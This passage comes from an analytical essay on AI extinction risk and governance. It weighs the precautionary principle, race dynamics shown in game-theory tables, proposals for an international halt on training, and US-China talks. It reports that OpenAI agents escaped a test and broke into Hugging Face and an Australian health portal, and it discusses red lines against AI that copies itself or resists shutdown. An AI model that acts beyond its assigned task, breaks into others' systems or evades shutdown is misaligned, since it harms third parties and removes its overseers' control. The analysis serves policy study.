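That warning is sensible but offers little reassurance about safety. The AI in the paperclip story has no malice either, and it is dangerous because it pursues a goal without regard for anything else. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

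The attack shows that a leading developer's control over its agents was weak. OpenAI failed to keep them inside a test, and Hugging Face didn't learn until later who had attacked it. But the attack is not evidence that AI is close to causing extinction. To cause extinction, agents would have to keep operating while people tried to stop them, gain a means of killing billions, and have a goal that led them to use it. These agents had a narrow goal, and the two companies contained the attack once they knew what was happening.

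The attack counts against parts of the normal-technology thesis. The agents did harm even though nobody had deployed them or trusted them with an important decision. If control without alignment isn't particularly hard, it is surprising that OpenAI failed at it during a test designed around hacking. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI neglected ordinary security measures that would have prevented the attack. They may be right, but agents that careful companies could control are still dangerous if the leading companies are careless.

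How much the attack should change someone's estimate of the risk depends on their other beliefs. Suppose a person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, and thinks such an attack was three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Her estimate should rise to about 3%. If she thinks careless testing would have produced the attack in either case, her estimate should stay at 1%. So two people can agree on every fact in METR's report and still draw different conclusions about extinction.

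### How large a risk creates a duty

Governments have long had to act on risks they couldn't measure, and many have adopted some form of the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is modest because it rules out one excuse for doing nothing without specifying how much to do. In 1998, a group of scientists and activists went further in the Wingspread Statement, which placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. Häggström wants AI developers to carry the same burden.

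The usual criticism of the strong version of the precautionary principle is that it forbids everything, including bans on technology, because bans also carry risks. If AI were banned, for example, people might die for lack of new medicines. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed this criticism in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that people miss the contradiction because they apply the principle only to the dangers they have in mind.

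The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that people should follow the principle and guard against the worst outcome if they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they would give up, and face a worst outcome that is both unacceptable and realistic. Existential risk from AI clearly meets the condition about probabilities, and nobody disputes that extinction is unacceptable. But an 80-year-old hoping for a cure from AI cares a great deal about the gains, and sceptics dispute whether extinction is realistic.

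Another approach is to let the required evidence depend on what the duty would cost. At HSE's figure of £1 million for preventing one death, the lives of eight billion people are worth £8,000 trillion. The costs in this table are invented, but they show how small a reduction in the risk of extinction would justify each precaution:

| Precaution | Assumed cost | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies it |
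|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of one model | £10 million | 1 in 800 million |
| Delaying one model by several weeks | £1 billion | 1 in 8 million |
| A long halt across the industry | £1 trillion | 1 in 8,000 |

Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 800 million from no risk. If a risk that small can justify a precaution, so can almost any danger someone can imagine, so the calculation must also require some evidence of how the danger could arise. The 2026 incidents provide evidence of the early steps towards loss of control, but not of the later ones. That seems enough to justify the inexpensive precautions, such as containing and monitoring agents, admitting outside evaluators and reporting break-ins. Most sceptics would accept these anyway, because a company has an ordinary duty to prevent its software from breaking into other people's computers.

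A sceptic and a defender of the strict view would disagree mainly about the halt, and uncertainty alone doesn't settle that disagreement in the sceptic's favour. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that the risk of extinction is zero, but allows a 5% chance that it is 1%. Her overall estimate of the risk is then 1 in 2,000, and a halt that removed more than a quarter of that risk would pass the test in the table. To oppose the halt, she would need another argument, for example that it wouldn't reduce the risk, or that it would cost far more than £1 trillion once she counts the people who would die waiting for cures.

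Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation altogether, because both the probabilities and the costs are poorly grounded. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to a government-imposed halt, but a much weaker one to a developer's duty to restrain itself, because a company that decides not to train a model restricts only its own freedom.

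## The case for binding international rules

Like the conditional view, the case for binding international rules starts from the problem that a developer can't stop its rivals by holding back. Each developer or state gains by moving first, while everyone shares the danger.

Even a government that cares about its citizens has too little reason to act. Suppose an American company's next model carries a 1% risk of human extinction. That is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths, but only a little over 3 million of them would be American, because about 96% of the world's people live elsewhere. Three million expected deaths should still be enough to make a government act, if it believes the estimate. But if it stops its own companies and another country's companies then build the same model, its citizens still face the danger and its companies have lost their lead.

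### Two versions of the race

Game theory can show when restraint is stable. In the table below, states A and B each choose whether to restrain their developers or let them race. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to race to develop AI or to hold back. Racing gets A 4 points instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races, so A does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it because each side gains by breaking them. A penalty for racing, such as sanctions, can solve it. If the penalty were more than 1 point, each state would do better by holding back whatever the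 other did. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be more than 2 points.

Suppose both states fear the technology more, so each values winning the race alone at 2.5 instead of 4. This fear should also lower the other payoffs from racing, but lowering this one is enough to produce a different game.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.5 |
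| **A races** | 2.5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by showing restraint if it expects B to do the same, but it should still race if it expects B to race. This creates two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

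In this version, the states need assurance more than penalties. On these numbers, A should restrain only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections could raise A's confidence, and early warning of cheating could limit A's losses if B betrays it. If early warning raised the payoff of a lone restrainer from 0 to 0.5, A would need to be only a little more than 50% confident. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) argues that uniform safety rules provide similar assurance, because each developer knows that its competitors are more likely to follow them.

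Which payoff table fits depends on how dangerous governments think the race is. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is dangerous enough to be a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion after adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Even a small risk can remove the advantage of racing alone. If winning alone is worth 4 and a catastrophe is worth −96, a government that sees a 1% chance of catastrophe expects 3 from racing alone, no more than from mutual restraint. But a government that thinks the chance is zero still expects 4.

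*The Manhattan Trap* also doubts that any realistic commitment can change the payoffs when states think their survival is at stake. If so, penalties may not be enough to stop a state that believes it must win, and a treaty would depend on governments first coming to fear the race itself. Four MIRI researchers conceded in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. President Trump's refusal this September to slow down suggests that little has changed.

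Companies are in a slightly different position because they compete again with every new model. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that the threat of retaliation and the promise of reciprocity can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. A company that broke an agreement on testing, for example, could expect its rivals to drop their own tests. That threat is much weaker if the company believes its next model will give it a permanent lead, since its rivals might never get a chance to retaliate.

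### A model with more than two competitors

The tables leave out how many competitors there are and what they know about one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that includes both:

1. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
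2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Precautions therefore always slow a team down.
3. The winner's chance of avoiding disaster equals its level of safety. A team that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.
4. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

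In the model's Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing its level of safety while the others kept theirs. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the chance of disaster in this equilibrium with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en. The table applies the model's formulas with μ set to 2, which means the largest possible difference in capability matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

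| What teams know about capabilities | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this case, more rivals, more enmity and, less intuitively, more information all make a disaster more likely. A leading team that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting them would change who wins.

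Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a team capable enough to take precautions and still finish first. With the importance of capability (μ) at 4 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own if enmity is low and capability matters little.

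An international rule could set a minimum level of safety, so that nobody could win by going below it. Governments could also merge projects, or build enough trust to reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities can increase risk, which complicates the case for transparency. OpenAI's perplexity figures, for example, may have given its rivals a reason to hurry. This is not an argument against publishing safety measures, and Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

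The percentages are illustrative, because the model covers a single race with one winner and one chance of disaster. Real developers release a series of AI systems, and a careless developer may lose customers or have to pause after an incident. Precautions can also improve a product, so they don't always slow a company down. The effects of enmity and of the number of rivals are more credible than the percentages because they don't depend on the exact formula.

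### The argument from the right to life

States might already have a duty to regulate AI, even without a new treaty. Three law professors in Hong Kong, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, derive this duty from the right to life. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and several regional treaties protect the right to life. These treaties bind states, not companies, but a state must also protect people from threats that companies create.
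2. The threat doesn't have to be imminent. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, said that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies.
3. The threat doesn't have to be certain either, because the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law.
4. States must therefore assess the risk from AI and regulate its development. For dangerous activities such as running a waste site near homes, the European Court of Human Rights has required rules on licensing, security and supervision.
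5. States must also cooperate. In 2001 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and Britain to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a state can be responsible for serious environmental harm that activities on its territory cause abroad.

The third step is the most contested. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general law, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. Lawyers also disagree about whether the principle requires states to regulate or only permits them to. Even if it only permits regulation, a government could cite it if another state challenged its limits on AI as a barrier to trade.

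The second step also has difficulties. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. A possible catastrophe at an unknown date would probably fail that test. Druzin and colleagues consider the test too narrow for society-wide dangers, and point out that in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) the Committee considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. However, the Committee found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders who had complained. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to protect people from superintelligence.

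Other critics reject the precautionary approach because AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are speculative. The legal scholar John McGinnis makes this argument, citing Cass Sunstein's criticism of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein himself makes an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He accepts a large margin of safety in such cases, provided that regulators choose the cheapest measures that achieve it.

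A larger problem is that human rights law is hard to enforce against China and the United States, the two governments that matter most. Druzin and colleagues chose it partly because its tribunals can hear complaints, as they already do about climate change. But China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 and has never ratified it, and the United States has ratified it without letting individuals bring complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee. The right to life is also part of customary law, which binds every state, but customary law doesn't give anyone a court in which to sue either government.

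Even if a court accepted every step of the argument, states could choose how to comply, and Druzin and colleagues don't specify what form regulation should take. A state might satisfy the duty by licensing and inspecting its own developers. The argument therefore supports a duty to regulate more strongly than it supports any particular international limit on training.

### Why national laws and pledges fall short

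According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up within about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, they expect a company in another country to catch up, probably within a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research. If the six-month guess is even roughly right, an American law alone could not secure that much time.

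Companies might also leave countries with strict rules. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for an international agreement, argues that a treaty would prevent this by harmonising the rules. A developer that moved would still be subject to the EU's AI Act if it sold its models in Europe, but it could do its most dangerous research in a country with weak rules and keep the result for itself.

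Andrea Miotti, the head of the campaign group ControlAI, makes a similar complaint about American policy in a June 2026 essay for Persuasion. After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of models before deployment. It later used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Miotti thinks both measures miss the main danger, which is that companies are trying to build superintelligence. A review before deployment comes too late if the model is already dangerous inside the company, and restricting foreign customers doesn't stop anyone from training the next model.

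Voluntary pledges don't change what a company gains by racing, which is the problem shown in the first payoff table. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Pledges also differ between companies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes that several developers have set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and proposes that governments harmonise and strengthen them. Without common thresholds, one company could release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

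A binding rule would most help a company that wants to be careful but fears losing to a careless one. That company's best excuse for building is that a rival will do so anyway, and the rule would take away that excuse unless a rival broke the law.

### Three proposals for binding limits

Three of the main proposals differ in what they would forbid and for how long:

| Proposal | What it forbids | When the limit ends | Enforcement |
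|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues | New training above 10^24 operations, and research that advances towards superintelligence | Once it is safe to continue, possibly after decades | Monitoring of AI chips, sanctions, and disruption of a violator's project if these fail |
| Miotti's prohibition, in Persuasion | Developing superintelligence | No stated end | National bans, with sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against outsiders |
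| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses and behaviours that governments still have to choose | No stated end | A treaty, national licences, audits and penalties, and an international verification body |

#### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft sets a very low limit on training compute: 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the draft's limit. People could keep using existing models, but an international body would have to approve and monitor new training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, even at perfect efficiency, would need about two years to reach the upper limit.

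Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but think a limit on compute would fail without such restrictions. Better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's figure. If that continued for three years, training with 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. The authorities would have to keep lowering the limit, eventually to the level of home computers.

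They would lift the halt only after alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. The draft's conditions are demanding but vague. Governments could argue for keeping the halt by asking for a longer record, or for ending it by claiming that experts already agreed.

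Any country could join the agreement, as in Zeng's mechanism, but the United States and China would initially be the only members of its executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. This is realistic, because no halt would work without those two countries, though it gives other countries little reason to regard the rules as their own.

Countries that refused to join would be unable to buy AI chips and could face economic sanctions. If these measures failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. Such action would be the strongest penalty in any of the three proposals and the most dangerous, especially against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead, and surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They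 accept these because they consider a race to superintelligence worse.

#### Miotti's prohibition

In his essay for Persuasion, Miotti argues that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), he urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

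A ban on superintelligence would be hard to enforce directly, because officials can't test for superintelligence until somebody has built it. Miotti's June essay doesn't specify which training runs would be illegal. MIRI's draft avoids this difficulty by treating unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, but this would also ban a lot of training that is probably harmless. Any workable version of Miotti's ban would need a similar rule, so it would probably restrict more than its name suggests.

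#### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. It has more than 300 prominent signatories, including Zeng and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The campaign doesn't endorse particular red lines but gives examples, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, and on AI that people can't immediately shut down if they lose control of it.

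This vagueness probably helped the campaign to attract so many signatories, but governments would have to settle what the lines mean. A company that deliberately used a model to build its successor could say it had authorised the improvement, so the line on self-improvement might not stop the work that most worries the laboratories. The line on shutting AI down could be much stricter than it looks. A developer can't shut down other people's copies of a model once it has published the weights, so a literal reading might forbid publishing the weights of any powerful model. One signatory, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes weights.

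The campaign's organisers say they have spoken to diplomats from more than twenty countries, but they report no treaty negotiations. Participants in all six of the campaign's workshops raised the same six concerns, including loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. This shows some agreement about the risks, which is easier to reach than agreement on a prohibition.

#### Starting with smaller steps

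Scher and colleagues accept that governments won't sign their full agreement now, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. This makes sense in a trust dilemma, because each promise one government keeps makes the next promise less risky for the other. But Miotti thinks that within a few years, the computing power needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. If he is right, governments that build trust gradually might be ready to agree to a ban only after they have lost the ability to enforce it.

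## The case against binding international rules

In June 2023, the same month as Zeng's essay, the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, published nearly the opposite argument. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) calls proposals to control AI through a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He asks whether such control is practical and whether it could create greater existential risks than those it addresses. He does accept that autonomous weapons may need some precautionary rules and that international agreements can help against malicious uses of AI.

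### A global regulator could become too powerful

An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project could also abuse its power. Thierer criticises people who propose grand schemes "enforced by enlightened global bureaucracies" without considering how much enforcement would restrict liberty. He takes most of his examples from Nick Bostrom, whose proposals he considers the most specific. Bostrom lists surveillance among the ways to stop people from carrying out destructive acts.

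The US government worries more about who would run the regulator. In February 2026 the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace objected at the UN General Assembly to a panel of 40 scientists that writes reports. She said the US would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk (2026) reported.

Companies could also capture a regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable because it would need staff who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies it would regulate.

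How serious these dangers are depends on the regulator's powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and reports violations to the UN Security Council, but it can't close a reactor or arrest anyone. An AI agency with similar powers would be hard to turn into a tyranny, though it would also be less able to stop a determined state. A treaty could limit capture by setting minimum rules and letting each country keep stricter ones and its own regulator. A company would then have to win over several regulators instead of one. Power is also concentrated without a regulator, because a few executives then decide how much risk everyone bears.

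Thierer also warns that controls could create hostilities between nations. This is a serious problem for MIRI's draft agreement, which would let members disrupt a violator's project if sanctions failed. Suppose a treaty cut the risk of extinction from AI by 1 percentage point, saving 80 million expected lives, but enforcing it added a 5% chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people. The added risk of war would mean 50 million expected deaths, so the treaty would still be worthwhile. If it cut the risk from AI by only half a point, it would save 40 million expected lives and would no longer be worthwhile. So someone who thinks the risk from AI is small has good reason to reject military enforcement, even if they would accept inspections.

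### Rules written now could suit the wrong technology

Thierer prefers "permissionless innovation" as the default, meaning that people may develop a technology unless somebody shows that it is harmful. The precautionary principle would require them to get approval first, which he argues prevents them from learning by trial and error. He cites the engineer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for halting this kind of learning in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. Thierer warns that if a society makes policy by imagining the worst, "best-case scenarios will never come about".

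Excessive rules can do great harm. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If excessive rules stopped countries from building more reactors, people probably died as a result.

International rules are also harder to correct than national ones. Governments have never amended the text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The pause letter used GPT-4 as the threshold for which systems it covered, and that threshold quickly became outdated. An AI treaty with a threshold that aged as badly would soon cover either nearly every model or the wrong ones.

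But a treaty can include a procedure for updating its rules. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every party without further ratification. Governments may be less willing to accept such votes on AI, since a majority of other countries could then restrict one of their most valuable industries.

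The argument about learning is weaker for existential risk than for reactors. Bostrom, whom Thierer quotes, says that people can't approach such risks by trial and error, because nobody would survive the error to learn from it. They can still learn from smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The argument therefore supports permissionless innovation for most uses of AI, where a mistake is limited and somebody can fix it, but not for training the most capable models. If those models are also the ones that would cure diseases, a binding rule still causes the loss that Bostrom calculated for delay.

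### Honest countries could fall behind cheats

Thierer argues that many nations would never agree to give up AI capabilities "when adversaries are advancing their own". He quotes the Arizona State University scholar Braden Allenby, who predicts that cultures that block a technology will "eventually be dominated by those that embrace it". A country that honoured a treaty while its rival cheated might end up less safe and less powerful.

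Thierer also doubts that the nuclear precedent applies. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 when he wrote, but he thinks nobody can tell how much of the decline was due to treaties and how much to the weapons' enormous cost. Software has no physical form, so cost would constrain it less. He quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who says that uranium and centrifuges are scarce and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are easy to get and have countless legal uses.

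This is truer of AI in general than of frontier training, which needs many specialised chips. Training with 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for a year at typical efficiency. Experts disagree about how easily inspectors could find such a cluster.

Even a country that cheated undetected for two years might not get far ahead. If it secretly trained models on a cluster 1% as powerful as those of the countries that kept the treaty, its two years of training would equal about a week on their chips. If those countries had kept their chips and staff, they could catch up quickly once they discovered the cheating.

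A treaty could fail if a cheating country found better algorithms and needed far fewer operations to train its model, or if the model escaped control before anyone discovered the cheating. And if the honest countries keep their chips so that they can restart quickly, any of them could also leave the treaty quickly, which makes the others nervous. Still, a treaty should be compared with having no treaty, in which case the same rival could train openly on every chip it could buy.

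### Large companies could benefit from the rules

The AI researcher Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. On this view, rules protect established companies from new ones. The suspicion has some basis, because OpenAI's Sam Altman was among those who suggested that the world probably needs a global regulator, as Thierer records.

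Regulation has strengthened large companies before. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week of the EU's privacy law taking effect in 2018, websites had cut their use of outside technology vendors for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors, so the market became about 17% more concentrated, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

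How much rules shield established companies from new competitors depends on the cost of compliance relative to a new company's other costs. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. A $10 million outside evaluation would add about 7%, which is a burden but unlikely to decide who can compete. The same evaluation would ruin a start-up that had spent $1 million on training, so the rules have to exempt such companies, as California's law mostly does through its revenue threshold.

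A halt would protect established companies in a different way. MIRI's draft would stop the leading companies from training new models too, but would let everyone keep using existing ones. Whichever company had the best model when the halt began could then sell it for years without facing a new competitor. Governments could tax those profits or require the company to license the model, but someone would have to write that into the agreement.

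### Countries without frontier developers could be locked out

Rich countries have written most of the existing rules on AI. Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that a UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly poorer ones, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Poorer countries might reasonably fear that a treaty would permanently allow only some states to build powerful AI and leave the rest having to buy it.

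India made this complaint about nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers and is meant to stop any other country from becoming one, and India never signed it. In 1998, the year India tested more bombs, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its government, called the system "nuclear apartheid". An AI treaty that let American and Chinese companies continue under licence but stopped an Indian company from starting would invite the same response.

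The Non-Proliferation Treaty does promise its members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. An AI treaty could similarly promise cheap access to existing models and help with using them. Countries without frontier developers also have much to gain from limits. In the earlier example of an American model with a 1% risk of extinction, about 77 million of the 80 million expected deaths would be outside the United States, among people with no vote there. These countries therefore have a stronger complaint against rules that other countries write than against binding rules in general.

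### How states voted on Russia's draft

These disagreements came to a vote in late November 2026 in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions. Russia had introduced a draft resolution with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. Sputnik reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47.

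China, India, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to the Russian news site Nakanune (2026). Russia's deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that the supporters didn't want "a handful of states and corporations" to decide their digital future. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a meaningful part in setting the rules as well as in using the technology.

The opponents gave varied reasons. EconoTimes reports that the United States thought the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before its substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money that poorer countries would need to take part properly in the UN's next global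 dialogue on AI.

The vote is a poor guide to how states would vote on binding safety rules. The EU opposed the draft although it has some of the world's strictest AI laws, and Russia sponsored it without proposing any limit on training. General Assembly resolutions of this kind also aren't legally binding. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

The vote does show that agreement has become harder. In 2024 the United States supported a Chinese resolution on access to AI, which the UN General Assembly adopted, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which created the scientific panel and the global dialogue, passed without a vote. In February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members and lost it by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay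 on its side. America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the panel, but many of them opposed Russia's draft nine months later.

### Whether the United States and China would join

The objections so far concern how a treaty would work. A simpler objection is that the two countries with the leading developers won't sign one.

#### The American position

At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred name for AI. In the same remarks, which VOA reported, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". He seems willing to accept some precautions, as long as no international body imposes them.

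His officials apply this even to weak international measures. According to the United Nations, the United States objected to the UN's scientific panel "with sovereignty in mind". The United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one in 2024, and said the text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

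#### The Chinese position

China says it wants global governance of AI, with the UN at its centre. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, has called the UN the "most representative and most inclusive international forum" for this. The Russian site CNews (2026) reports that at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, China called for restrictions on AI and close cooperation on safety, while Fu accused some major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony".

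But China has not offered to slow down. When Amodei called for slower progress that month, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that scaremongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only obstruct sound governance, according to OhmyNews. Guo was objecting to alarm rather than to rules, but China gives up very little by supporting UN rules while the United States blocks them, so nobody knows which limits it would accept for its own companies. China also has a strategic reason to want limits on the most advanced AI, because they would hold back the leader most.

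#### The talks between the two governments

Since September, the two governments have been discussing AI directly:

| Step | What it commits them to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at Xi Jinping's state visit, September 2026 | Hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident, and what each side must tell the other |
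| Speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, 10 November | Nothing, because it set out one government's aims | Whether China shares those aims |
| Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen, 19 November | Nothing in writing, though Bessent reported an understanding that people must be involved in military decisions | What "involved" means, and which military actions it covers |

The September agreement is the only one of these with specific tasks. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

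In his November speech, Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. According to Mint, he said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and establish a direct channel for alerts. He still listed the channel as an aim, which suggests it wasn't yet working.

Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Rediff (2026), Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. China's state news agency, Xinhua, said only that Xi had urged both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". No written statement after the talks included the understanding on military decisions. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden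 agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting.

None of this limits what either country's developers may train, but the incident channel could still be valuable. OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian health portal, and the company took 83 days to tell anyone there. If an American agent broke into a Chinese military network instead, China might mistake the accident for an attack, and an early call from the US government could prevent a dangerous response. But the government can only pass on what it knows, so the channel also needs a domestic rule that makes developers report such break-ins promptly.

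#### Whether their refusal is permanent

The United States has changed its position before, as its votes at the UN show, and could do so again. Some American politicians already want much stricter rules. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Rivals have also signed treaties in worse conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

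The United States may also object more to the UN than to shared limits. In 2025 it voted against a UN text on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, but a year later, according to Bessent, it agreed with China on human involvement in major military actions generally. A treaty the two governments negotiated themselves might therefore have a better chance than one that began in the General Assembly. But neither has yet said it would accept binding limits on training, so the objection to binding rules accurately describes the situation in 2026.

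### What opponents would do instead

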